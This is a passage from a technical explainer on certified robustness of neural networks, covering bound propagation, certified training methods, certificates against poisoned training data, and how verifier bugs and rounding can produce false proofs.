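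$$e_1'=(1-\alpha)\,e_1-0.6\,\alpha\,e_2-0.6\,\alpha\,e_3,$$

and the same rule applies to the other two weights. If each distance can be anything from $-r$ to $r$, the largest possible $e_1'$ is $(1-\alpha)r+1.2\alpha r=(1+0.2\alpha)r$. With $\alpha=0.1$, the exact box grows by 2% per step and is 2.7 times as wide after 50 steps. In every actual run, the combined distance from the optimum shrinks by at least 4% per step, to 13% or less of its initial value.

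The growth is far slower than with plain intervals, and Lorenz and colleagues observed no divergence in their experiments. Still, exact steps do not guarantee stable bounds. If the features are uncorrelated, each weight moves independently in this model and the box shrinks as it should. Longer windows also help because they preserve the relations between weights for several steps.

### What exact steps cost

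MIBP-Cert solves two optimisation problems for each weight and constant at every step, so the Two-Moons network, which has 102 of them, requires 204 problems per step. With batches of 100 examples, each problem has about 2,200 yes-or-no choices, which come from the 20 hidden units and two classes for each example. On up to 32 processor cores, a pass through the 100 training points took an average of 19 seconds at $\epsilon=0.0001$, compared with 0.01 seconds for FullCert.

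Solvers rule out most combinations of choices quickly, but their success depends on the attack and the batch. Lorenz and colleagues counted the branches that the solver explored in the first two steps:

| Batch size | $\epsilon=0.01$ | $\epsilon=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 36 |
| 100 | 116 | 174,552 |

Larger networks also take longer. In a test with one pass at $\epsilon=0.01$, increasing the number of hidden units from 20 to 30 raised the parameter count by half, from 102 to 152, and the time almost sixfold, from 4.8 to 27.7 seconds. The running time currently rules out networks as large as those that interval methods can handle.

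### Settings that practitioners can change

Taking fewer training steps is often the simplest way to tighten an interval bound, since each step adds width. This may mean fewer passes through the data or larger steps. FullCert recommends small steps in its analysis, so that the box does not reach the optimum too early, but its experiments on Two-Moons did not support this. Certified accuracy was 71% with a step size of 0.01, 75% with 1.0 and 72% with 10. The paper suggests that larger steps reach good weights sooner and so accumulate less looseness.

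The one-weight model shows the same effect. With $\alpha=0.1$, bringing the weight within 1% of its initial distance from the target takes 44 steps, and the interval width is then 13. With $\alpha=0.5$, it takes seven steps and the width is 3.2. With $\alpha=0.9$, it takes two steps and the width is 0.52, compared with a true width of about 0.2. In real networks, the step size can only be raised so far before training becomes unstable.

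Larger batches reduce the effect of an attack on a fixed number of examples, as in the household-power experiment, and require fewer steps per pass. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, the label-flipping experiment on MNIST used all 60,000 images in a single batch and made only three passes. But larger batches don't reduce the attack's effect if the attacker can alter every example. FullCert's certified accuracy under such an attack was 72.5% with batches of 50 or 100 and 70.5% with batches of 500 or 1,000. Larger batches can also make methods that use a solver much slower, as the branch counts show.

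A smaller model usually gives tighter bounds, but it must still be large enough to learn the task. On Two-Moons, FullCert's certified accuracy rose from 71.5% with 10 hidden units per layer to 79% with 30, then fell to 63% with 40. If the attacker can change only labels, reducing the number of input features doesn't weaken the guarantee. Sosnin and colleagues compressed the MNIST images to 32 features before training. Changing the batch size, the number of passes or the model produces a different training run, so one has to compute a new certificate and should also check ordinary accuracy.

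The window length affects only the analysis, so the trained model stays the same. A linear program over the whole run is a reasonable next attempt after intervals. In the half-moons comparison, it came close to the exact one-step method, with a width of 207.7 against 198.5, and took about half the time. But it does not scale well to large networks, because it needs a variable for each product of a weight and an activation, for every example and every step. A layer with 10,000 weights, trained for 100 steps on batches of 1,000, would need about a billion variables.

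If the training run is short and the attacker has few options, solving the exact program over the whole run may be the best choice. Otherwise, the user can lengthen the windows until the solver starts to run out of time. Checking whether the solver finished each problem is essential, because an unfinished long window can give wider limits than a finished short one.

The user can combine the results of several sound methods. Each method produces a box that contains all the reachable weights, so the overlap of the boxes contains them too. For each weight, the user can keep the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit found by any method.

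## Changing the model or its training so that a bound is enough

A certificate only requires $U\le b$, so one can look for a network on which even a loose method gives a low $U$, instead of tightening the method. Since training already searches for weights with a low loss, including $U$ in the loss steers training towards networks that the bound can certify.

### Minimising an upper bound

The older way to make a network robust is adversarial training, which attacks each training example and minimises the loss on the altered version. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, point out that this minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. If the attack works badly on some network, that network gets a misleadingly low loss, and training moves towards it. Minimising an upper bound instead moves training away from networks where the bound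 is loose, because their loss is overestimated.

Suppose that training has to choose between three networks:

| Network | Loss found by the attack | True worst-case loss | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.8 | 9 |

Adversarial training picks A, where the attack misses most of the harm. Training on the upper bound picks B, whose true loss is half as large. More generally, if $\theta_U$ are the weights that minimise $U$, then

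$$J^\ast(\theta_U)\le U(\theta_U)\le U(\theta)\quad\text{for every }\theta.$$

The true worst case of the chosen network is therefore no higher than the best bound available on any network. Minimising the attack's loss gives no such limit. The most robust network in the table is C, but training on the upper bound rejects it because its bound is loose. The argument of Raghunathan and colleagues shows that minimising an upper bound is safe, but it doesn't show that doing so finds the best network.

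They tested the idea on MNIST, using networks with one hidden layer of 500 units and allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1. Their training loss included a semidefinite bound. The resulting network had a test error of 4.2% without an attack, and they proved that no attack could raise it above 35%. Kolter and Wong had developed a similar method with a linear-programming (LP) bound and supplied a network of the same size. Raghunathan and colleagues then applied both bounds to both networks:

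| Network trained on | Error under attack | Semidefinite bound | LP bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| LP bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each bound is useful on the network trained for it and nearly vacuous on the other. The 93% figure reflects a loose bound rather than a fragile network, since the LP bound proves that at most 26% of the test images are at risk. A bound's looseness therefore depends on the network as well as the method.

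### What a network gives up to suit interval bounds

Interval bounds are loose where related quantities partly cancel, but a network can sometimes avoid the cancellation. Suppose two hidden units both output $x$, which lies between 0 and 2, and the next layer computes $3x-2x$. Interval bounds give a range of −4 to 6, while the true range is 0 to 2. If the weights are 1 and 0 instead, the layer computes the same function and the interval is exact. Training on interval bounds favours the second pair of weights, and in this case the network loses no accuracy.

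But networks often need the cancellation. The one-input network from earlier, $\max(0,x)-2\max(0,x-\tfrac12)$, rises to a peak and falls again only because its second term outweighs its first. For $x$ between −1 and 1, its true maximum is 0.5, but interval bounds give 1. Lowering that bound requires shrinking the weight on the first term, which also lowers the peak. Training on a loose bound restricts the network in this way far more than robustness requires and reduces its ordinary accuracy, a problem researchers call over-regularisation.

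Suitable networks exist. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof that networks certifiable with intervals can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. But the proof does not show how to find such a network by training, or that it would be of a practical size.

### The interval loss and how to phase it in

For an image with correct class $y$, let $u_i$ be the interval upper bound on the score of class $i$ minus the score of class $y$. The interval loss is the usual cross-entropy loss with these bounds in place of the actual differences:

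$$\ell_{\text{IBP}}=\ln\Big(1+\sum_{i\ne y}e^{u_i}\Big).$$

The interval loss increases with every upper bound $u_i$, so it is at least as large as the worst-case loss. With two classes and a lead of 3 for the right class, the ordinary loss is $\ln(1+e^{-3})\approx0.05$. If the intervals allow the right class to fall behind by 1, the interval loss is $\ln(1+e)\approx1.31$. If the interval loss is below $\ln 2\approx0.69$, every $u_i$ is negative, which proves that the image is safe.

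At the start of training, the intervals in a deep network can be so wide that this loss is useless as a guide. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, therefore phased it in. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the schedule. The allowed change $\epsilon$ grows from 0 to its final value over hundreds of passes through the data, while $\kappa$ falls from 1 to 0 in the combined loss

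$$\kappa\,\ell+(1-\kappa)\,\ell_{\text{IBP}}.$$

The network thus learns the task first and adapts to the intervals gradually. In 2021, Shi and colleagues shortened the schedule by scaling the initial weights to keep intervals from growing rapidly from layer to layer, and by adding normalisation layers and a regularisation term. They also dropped the change in $\kappa$. Kaulen and colleagues consider dropping it a mistake, and in their experiments plain interval training gave better results when the ordinary loss kept more weight for longer.

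By the end of training, the interval bound can be very tight. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) used interval training on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 2/255, as part of *CTBENCH*, a benchmark that tunes and tests certified training methods under the same conditions. They certified 55.99% of the test images, and the network classified 56.10% correctly under their attack, so at most 0.11% of the test images were robust but uncertified. But accuracy on unaltered images was only 67.49%, compared with 91.27% for the same architecture after ordinary training.

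### Why tighter relaxations can train worse networks

Training with a tighter relaxation often produces worse networks in practice, although it should produce better ones if loose bounds over-regularise. Jovanović and colleagues trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST with several relaxations, for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and certified each trained network with the relaxation used to train it. They measured a relaxation's tightness by how many images it certifies on an ordinarily trained network as the allowed change grows.

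| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox (exact linear layers, intervals for unstable ReLUs) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN with interval limits in the hidden layers | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

This is the paradox of certified training. The failure must lie in the search for good weights, not in the tighter relaxation's ability to certify. hBox is provably at least as tight as intervals, so on the network where intervals do best, it certifies every image that intervals certify. A perfect optimiser using hBox would therefore do at least as well as one using intervals.

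One explanation is that some bounds jump as the weights change. Take a unit $\max(0,x+w)$ with $x$ between −1 and 1. Its true minimum is 0 whenever $w\le1$. CROWN's lower line has slope 0 if $w\le0$, which gives the correct bound of 0. Once $w$ is positive, the slope switches to 1 and the bound becomes $w-1$, so it falls from 0 to almost −1. Suppose training should raise this bound and $w$ is 0.1. The bound is −0.9 and its gradient points towards larger $w$, where the bound reaches 0 only at $w=1$. Lowering $w$ by just 0.1 would also bring the bound to 0, but the gradient doesn't reflect the jump. Intervals give the exact minimum of 0 for all $w\le1$.

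Jovanović and colleagues also blame sensitivity, their term for how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If the first-layer weights all shift along a line, interval bounds change piecewise linearly. In Fast-Lin and CROWN, the slope of a ReLU's upper line is a ratio, $u/(u-l)$, and backward substitution combines these ratios across layers. The final bound is then a ratio of polynomials, whose degree by their formula can reach 60,000 in the worst case for two hidden layers of 100 units. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

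The two properties are consistent with the results in the table, since hBox is discontinuous, Fast-Lin is sensitive, and CROWN has both problems. However, when Jovanović and colleagues modified the relaxations to repair one property, they often damaged another, and none of the modified versions outperformed the interval relaxation. Their evidence is mostly a correlation across a handful of methods.

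Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested the explanation more directly. They averaged the loss over small random changes to the weights, which removes jumps and flattens minor local optima without changing the relaxation. The table shows certified accuracy for a small network, always measured with the same complete verifier:

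| Data and allowed change | Intervals, ordinary gradients | CROWN, ordinary gradients | CROWN, smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 22.19% |

Smoothing helped CROWN in three of the four settings, and CROWN with smoothing beat intervals for small changes. Intervals still did better for large changes, so a rough loss surface cannot fully explain their advantage. The smoothed runs also started from adversarially trained networks, which may account for part of the gain.

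A version of smoothing that needs less computation averages gradients at two randomly shifted sets of weights. It allows a fairer comparison because the other training settings are the same. On a somewhat larger CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, it raised the certified accuracy of CROWN training from 53.16% to 54.91%. Interval training reached only 45.36% on that network, so CROWN was already ahead without smoothing. The paradox is common but not universal, and it is most consistent for large changes. Balauca and colleagues could not run their method on the seven-layer network that most recent work uses, because CROWN bounds take too much computation on it.

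According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), intervals are still at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training methods.

### Training on estimates that are not bounds

Recent methods reduce over-regularisation by training on a loss that is not guaranteed to be an upper bound. They combine interval bounds, which overestimate the worst case, with attacks, which underestimate it.

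SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, first runs an adversarial attack on the image, then computes interval bounds over a small box around the altered image instead of over the whole set of allowed changes. The intervals are much narrower for a small box, but the box may not contain the worst input.

TAPS divides the network instead of the inputs. It carries intervals through the first layers and then searches for the most harmful point in the resulting box by attacking the remaining layers. The overestimate from the first step and the underestimate from the second partly cancel.

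De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, showed that much simpler mixtures work as well. Their method MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses,

$$(1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,\ell_{\text{IBP}},$$

and CC-IBP averages the score differences before computing the loss. Suppose there are two classes. The wrong class minus the right class is −1 under the attack, 0.2 in the true worst case and 5 according to intervals. With $\alpha=0.1$, CC-IBP uses a difference of $0.9\times(-1)+0.1\times5=-0.4$, for a loss of 0.51. MTL-IBP gives 0.78. The true worst-case loss is 0.80, so neither method has computed an upper bound. The interval loss alone would be 5.01.

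In this example, the difference of −0.4 makes the image look safe, although some allowed change causes the network to misclassify it. A training loss of this kind is therefore not a valid certificate. The final guarantee is still sound because a separate sound method checks the finished network. The proof that $U\ge J^\ast$ applies to one function $f(x,\theta)$ with known weights, however they were chosen, so a bad training loss can lower certified accuracy but cannot create a false certificate.

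De Palma and colleagues found that an $\alpha$ whose loss comes closer to the true worst case does not necessarily train a better network. The choice of $\alpha$ also determines how easy the network is to verify. Near 0, training is almost purely adversarial, and the network is hard to verify even with a complete verifier. Near 1, a bound that takes little compute is enough, but the network is less accurate. The right value therefore depends on the verifier that will check the network.

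Interval bounds alone are no longer enough for the networks that do best against small input changes. In the published figures that Kaulen and colleagues list for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, incomplete verification certified 51.35% of the test images and complete verification certified 63.24%. Branch and bound therefore added about 12 points, and training had made the network simple enough for this search to finish on most images.

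### Current accuracy on photographs

The first pair of results in each row below comes from Mao and colleagues, and the second from the 2026 study by Kaulen and colleagues. The 2026 study tuned all the settings of each method together and looked for the best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and 100,000 training images of 64 by 64 pixels.

| Data and allowed change | Method | CTBench: ordinary | CTBench: certified | 2026 study: ordinary | 2026 study: certified |
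|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Intervals | 67.49% | 55.99% | 69.18% | 55.99% |
| | SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 80.15% | 64.44% |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Intervals | 48.51% | 35.28% | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| | SABR | 52.71% | 35.34% | 56.06% | 34.26% |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 35.41% | 54.18% | 35.27% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Intervals | 26.77% | 19.82% | 32.12% | 21.60% |
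| | SABR | 30.58% | 20.96% | 42.10% | 27.42% |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 27.73% | 39.75% | 30.67% |

For small input changes, combining attacks with interval training brings large gains over interval training alone. At 8/255, all the methods certify about 35%, as interval training already did in 2021, and further tuning has mostly improved ordinary accuracy. Networks built to have a small Lipschitz constant do better at this size, so De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limitation there.

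Many of the smaller differences in the table mean little. Kaulen and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 0.5 points between training runs that differed only in random seed. They also followed the usual practice of tuning on the test set, which they call clearly problematic. When they tuned on separate data for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, every method's results got worse. The certificates for individual test images are still valid, but the percentages overstate how well the methods would do on new images.

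De Palma added an adversarially trained teacher. The new network has to match the teacher's internal features as well as minimise a CC-IBP loss. On average over six runs, this gave 81.59% ordinary and 64.43% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 43.86% and 27.61% on TinyImageNet at 1/255. On ImageNet64, a version of ImageNet with small images, it gave 28.62% and 14.12%. The TinyImageNet result is about four points higher in ordinary accuracy and three points lower in certified accuracy than the best 2026 result for MTL-IBP.

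Comparing a teacher with the network trained from it shows what certified training adds. De Palma could certify 1.2% of the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255 for the teacher and 64.4% for the network trained from it. Yet over the whole test set, the teacher had higher ordinary accuracy (88.23% against 81.55%) and resisted a strong attack slightly more often (73.26% against 70.71%). The teacher may well be the more robust of the two, even though hardly any of its robustness can be proved.

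### Voting against poisoned data

None of these methods protects against altered training data, because they certify the network only after training. Changing the training procedure $M$ to limit each training example's influence can make a guarantee against such poisoning easy to prove.

Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020, splits the training set into $k$ separate parts and trains one model on each. All $k$ models then vote on the class of an input. The rule that assigns an example to a part may use only that example, so changing one example cannot move any others. Each model's training must also be repeatable, with fixed initial weights and a fixed order of examples. A model whose part contains no altered example is therefore identical to the one that clean data would have produced.

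If the rule ignores labels, a flipped label stays in its part and can alter only one model. So $n$ flips can change at most $n$ votes. The worst use of a vote is to take it from the winning class and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. With $v_1$ votes for the winner and $v_2$ for the runner-up, and counting a tie as a failure, the prediction is certain to survive

$$n\le\left\lfloor\frac{v_1-v_2-1}{2}\right\rfloor$$

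flipped labels. Suppose that 100 models classify a handwritten digit, and 58 vote for "3", 33 for "8" and 9 for other digits. The formula gives 12. After 12 changed votes, "3" still leads by 46 to 45, and after 13 it loses by 45 to 46.

Adding or removing an example also affects only one part. Replacing an example with an entirely different one counts as two changes, because the old example leaves one part and the new one may join another.

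This calculation needs no gradients, intervals or solver, and it works for any kind of model. But it gives only a bound, because it assumes that one flipped label is enough to make any model vote for the runner-up. If every model in the example could withstand any four flips in its own part, the attacker would need at least five flips for each of 13 votes, or 65 in total. The prediction would then be safe against 64 flips, while the voting certificate covers only 12. Certifying the individual models can close some of this gap, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues extend their exact label-flipping certificates to such ensembles. Certified accuracy is looser still because it treats test points one at a time.

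Choosing the number of parts involves a trade-off much like the one in certified training. More parts mean more votes, so each altered example matters less. But each model then learns from fewer examples and makes more mistakes, which can shrink the winner's lead.

### Voting over random labels

Randomised smoothing uses noise to obtain a similar guarantee. In 2020, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues applied it to label-flipping attacks. Their classifier predicts the class that would win most often if models were trained on many copies of the dataset, each with some labels flipped at random. Each label an attacker flips changes the distribution of these noisy datasets only slightly.

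With two classes and a 30% chance of flipping each label, we can work out the effect of one attack exactly. A noisy dataset keeps the attacked example's original label with probability 0.7 before the attack and 0.3 after it. Suppose that the winning class has probability $p$ before the attack, with $p\ge0.7$. In the worst case, it wins on all the datasets that keep the original label, whose total probability falls from 0.7 to 0.3. The remaining $p-0.7$ comes from datasets with the flipped label, which become 7/3 times as likely. After the attack, the class still has a probability of at least

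$$0.3+\tfrac73\,(p-0.7).$$

If $p=0.8$, this is 0.53, so the prediction cannot change. If $p=0.75$, it is 0.42, and the method gives no certificate. With a 40% chance of flipping, any $p$ above 0.67 is enough, instead of 0.79. But the models then learn from noisier labels, which tends to lower $p$.

This certificate is also loose, because it must hold for every classifier that wins with probability $p$, including ones that depend on the attacked label far more than the actual classifier does. Estimating $p$ by training on random samples also makes the guarantee probabilistic. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoided sampling by using linear classifiers, for which they could bound $p$ mathematically.

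### Voting and parameter bounds on MNIST

Sosnin and colleagues compared Deep Partition Aggregation with Abstract Gradient Training in their label-flipping experiment on MNIST. Deep Partition Aggregation, using an ensemble of 3,000 models, gave stronger guarantees in every setting they tested. The ensemble took about 20 hours to train, or 24 seconds per model on average, while Abstract Gradient Training took seconds.

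With 3,000 parts, each model learns from an average of 20 images, or two per digit. That can be enough for a useful vote on handwritten digits, but a harder task would need far more. Even a unanimous vote can certify robustness to at most 1,499 flipped labels, or 2.5% of the training set.

The two methods also certify different things. The voting certificate applies only to the ensemble, so relying on it means running all 3,000 models for every prediction. Parameter bounds apply to a single network trained in the usual way. In this experiment, voting is the better choice for someone who is free to choose the classifier and can train that many models, but its certificate doesn't help someone who needs a guarantee for one particular training run.

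## Checking that a guarantee is sound and what it covers

Users usually receive a certificate as a number, such as a certified accuracy of 60%, with a short description of the allowed changes. The proof behind it assumes exact arithmetic and a bug-free program, and it applies only to attackers who make no other changes. Users can check all of this at least partly.

### Rounding

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, about seven in the common 32-bit format and sixteen in the 64-bit format. After each operation, they round the result to the nearest number they can store. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits, and a unit adds ten inputs of at most 0.004 each to the constant 1. The largest possible sum is 1.04. But if the program starts from 1.00 and adds 0.004, it rounds 1.004 back to 1.00. The same happens with the other nine additions, so the program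 reports an upper bound of 1.00. It would then certify that the sum never exceeds 1.02, which is false.

Outward rounding prevents this by rounding upper limits up and lower limits down. The first addition then gives 1.01, the second 1.02, and the final bound is 1.10. This bound is valid but too loose to confirm a limit of 1.06. With seven or sixteen digits, rounding loosens the bound far less, and the main drawback is the extra computing time.

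In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot tested several tools in 2026 on nine problems from a VNN-COMP benchmark, with five minutes per problem and the built-in attacks switched off. PyRAT is one of the few verifiers that can round outward, but it does so only on ordinary processors, where switching the rounding direction is slow. With outward rounding, it settled one problem. Its version for graphics processors, which does not round outward, settled the same problem but also declared two unsafe networks safe. α,β-CROWN made the same two mistakes on an ordinary processor and one of them on a graphics processor. It had made no errors on this benchmark in the competition, where it also ran attacks and could use a mixed-integer solver. Tsao and Talbot blame rounding for the false proofs but do not trace them to particular operations,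 so other faults in the programs may have contributed. Their own tool, JET, which rounds outward on both kinds of processor, made no mistakes but settled only two of the nine problems.

Exact arithmetic avoids rounding by storing each number as a ratio of two whole numbers. These whole numbers tend to get longer with every multiplication, which slows the calculation.

Another remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a small separate program can check it. The user then need only trust the checker. The proof must cover every subproblem the search discarded, so a long search produces a long proof. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for VNN-COMP.

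Even an exact calculation may not describe the program that people use, because the deployed network rounds too. If all ten inputs in the example equal 0.004, the exact sum is 1.04, which is provably above 1.02. A deployed program that rounds to three digits outputs 1.00 if it starts from 1.00, but 1.04 if it adds the small numbers first. *No Soundness in the Real World* therefore distinguishes theoretical soundness, a valid bound on the exact output, from practical soundness, a valid bound on what the deployed program computes. It presents networks that detect the order or precision of the operations and behave differently after deployment. These networks misled every verifier tested. *No Soundness in the Real World* also argues that practical soundness takes much more computation.

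Such networks are deliberately built as traps. For a network from a trusted source, rounding matters mainly when the bound is very close to the limit. An upper bound of −0.5 on the lead of a wrong class leaves plenty of room for rounding errors, but a bound of −0.0000001 computed with seven digits does not. Since 2026, VNN-COMP has given full points for a borderline counterexample, one that violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, but has not counted it as refuting another tool's proof.

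### A certifier that approved ties

Programming mistakes can do more damage than rounding. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) examines a certifier that Leino and colleagues published in 2021. The certifier uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast the difference between two class scores can change as the input changes. For an allowed input change of size $\epsilon$, it raises the score of every class other than the winner by $\epsilon$ times the constant for that class and the winner. If the winning score is still the highest, the prediction is safe.

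The program should leave only the winning class out of this comparison, but it mistakenly left out every class whose score equalled the winning score. In a tie between two classes, no rival remained, and the program certified the prediction for changes of any size. A tie should never be certified, because an arbitrarily small change can decide it either way. For example, a network with scores $0.9x$ and $-0.9x$ has a tie at $x=0$ and changes its prediction there. Tobler and colleagues confirmed that inputs with ties exist for realistic image classifiers and that an attacker who knows the weights can find them.

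Another mistake made the program underestimate the Lipschitz constants. To avoid dividing by zero, it added $10^{-9}$ to a quantity that can itself be smaller than that when weights are small. Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of an ordinary MNIST network and doubled those in the next, which hardly affects the true constants. The certifier then reported 98.42% certified accuracy for changes of up to 1.58 in Euclidean distance. Attacks within that distance succeeded on 8,682 of the images it had certified, so at most about 13% of the 10,000 test images were robust.

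The algorithm approaches the constant from below, so if it stops early, its answer is too small and the certificate may be false, even if the code is corrected. Tobler and colleagues replaced it with an algorithm that approaches from above, so stopping early only makes the bound looser. They wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool for checking proofs that code meets its specification. The certifier uses exact fractions, shortens them to 16 decimal places at each iteration, and adds a proven limit on the resulting error.

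On an MNIST network, the verified certifier proved 95.74% of predictions stable for changes of up to 0.3 in Euclidean distance, compared with 95.76% for the original program. Attacks showed that the true figure was at most 97.46%. Computing the constants took 17 minutes on a laptop, after which each prediction took about 8 milliseconds. For CIFAR-10, the same computation took 19 hours.

The greater drawback is that the verified certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without added constants. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 35.95% at a distance of 0.141, while the best unverified result that Tobler and colleagues cite for this distance is 78.1%, on a more advanced network. The specification also assumes that the network computes with exact numbers, so whether the certifier is sound in practice remains open. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point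 Execution* (2026) addresses this problem for certificates of the same kind.

### False proofs from leading verifiers

A false proof is hard to notice if nobody knows a counterexample. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) solved this by planting counterexamples, training 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting attacks in the surrounding region. Strong attacks failed to find 206 of the planted inputs. Any verifier that declares one of these cases safe has made a mistake.

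α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each gave ten false proofs in one of their modes, all on two networks with average-pooling layers, which average the values in a small moving window. Both tools used the same library for their bounds, and this library wrongly assumed that the window always moves by its own width. Its developers corrected the error after receiving the test cases. Anyone who had run both tools as a cross-check would have seen them agree on ten false results.

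The 2023 version of Marabou, another verifier, gave 29 false proofs on other networks. Its developers suspected a problem in its connection to an external solver but did not find the cause. The benchmark exposed no false proofs by PyRAT or the 2024 version of Marabou, but its networks are small and cover only a few kinds of layer, so either verifier could still be unsound.

Kaulen and colleagues included a version of SoundnessBench in the 2025 competition. In the regular track of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools had at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample. α,β-CROWN and CORA had one each, NeuralSAT had 94, and an unfinished early version of Agate had 955. Ladner and colleagues count both kinds of failure together, so these are not all false proofs.

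A user can run a similar test by attacking inputs that a method has certified. One successful attack within the allowed changes refutes the certificate, as it did for the small-weights error. Trying every case is even better on tiny problems, as the search heuristic of Sosnin and colleagues does for attacks that flip only a few labels.

### What a training certificate assumes

Certificates against poisoning apply to a particular training run. Sosnin and colleagues hold the starting weights, data order and settings constant in both *Abstract Gradient Training* and the later exact method, so a certificate does not cover a run that differs in any of these.

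| Assumption | How it can fail | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed starting weights | Someone retrains with another random seed | The new network has no certificate, even if the data are clean |
| Fixed data order | Someone withdraws an example and the program refills the batches | Other examples move to different batches, which the bound does not cover |
| Fixed settings | The developer chooses the step size or stopping time using data that an attacker can alter | The attacker can influence the setting as well as the gradients |
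| At most $n$ altered examples per batch | More than $n$ fall into one batch | The bound may fail, however few altered examples there are in total |

A method can cover several seeds by starting from a box of initial weights instead of a single point, but this loosens the bounds. In the one-weight model from earlier, with a step size of 0.1 and 50 steps, a starting range of width 0.01 adds about 0.00005 to the true final range but 1.17 to the interval bound.

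If an attacker can influence the tuning of a setting, a simple remedy is to certify a run with every value that tuning could select and report the highest upper bound. That bound holds whichever value the attacker causes the developer to choose.

A per-batch budget is easy to misread. If it allows ten altered examples per batch, the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who puts eleven in one batch. So if we don't know where the altered examples are, the guarantee covers only ten in the whole dataset. The exact method of Sosnin and colleagues counts its budget over the whole dataset instead.

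Data preparation can also invalidate a certificate. Many programs rescale each feature by its average over the training set. Altering one example then slightly changes all the others, so a perturbation model that allows changes to only $n$ examples no longer describes the attack. Repeating a run with the same seed may also give slightly different weights, because parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order.

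All of these certificates, however, hold even if the attacker knows the data, the network and the weights at every step, and adapts the attack as training proceeds.

### Why small pixel changes are a separate case

A certificate for small pixel changes bounds the worst case over only one set of images. If each pixel may change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the set excludes moving a white digit one pixel to the side, because some pixels at the digit's edge turn from black to white, a change of 1. It also excludes brightening the whole image by 0.15, and most rotations and stickers. The proof doesn't cover these changes, so the network may withstand all, some or none of them.

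How a paper measures distance matters as much as the distance it allows. Tobler and colleagues allow a Euclidean distance of 0.3 on MNIST. If an attacker spreads this evenly over all 784 pixels, each can change by only about 0.011. Other MNIST results allow every pixel to change by 0.3, which permits a Euclidean distance of up to 8.4. Certified accuracies for the two are not comparable, although both may appear as "$\epsilon=0.3$".

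Certified accuracy also describes only the test images. It predicts performance on new inputs only if they come from the same source, as Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) point out in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*. A system can avoid this assumption by certifying each new input as it arrives. But without a known correct answer, the certificate proves only that the prediction is stable.

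### Figures to report together

Certified accuracy alone cannot tell a fragile network from a loose bound. In this invented example, two networks have the same ordinary and certified accuracy on the same 1,000 test images, for the same allowed changes:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy under the best known attack | 62% | 85% |
| Certified accuracy | 60% | 60% |
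| Undecided | 2% | 25% |
| Computing time per image | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |

Network A is fragile. The attack changes its prediction on 28% of the images, and the network's true worst-case accuracy is between 60% and 62%. A better certifier could raise the certified accuracy by at most two points, so the network itself needs to improve.

For network B the range is 60% to 85%. Either the bound is loose or the attack is weak, and more computation may show which. Suppose that ten minutes per undecided image produces proofs for another 18% of the test set and successful attacks on another 2%. The range is then 78% to 83%, with 5% still undecided, so most of the original gap came from the loose bound. A reader who isn't told the computing times might mistake the rise from 60% to 78% for an improvement in the network.

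These figures also help check soundness. If certified accuracy is higher than accuracy under attack for the same images and allowed perturbations, at least one certificate is false. A useful report also states the exact perturbation model, hardware, time limit and numerical precision. For poisoning, it should include the random seed and whether the budget applies to each batch or the whole dataset.

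### The price of abstaining

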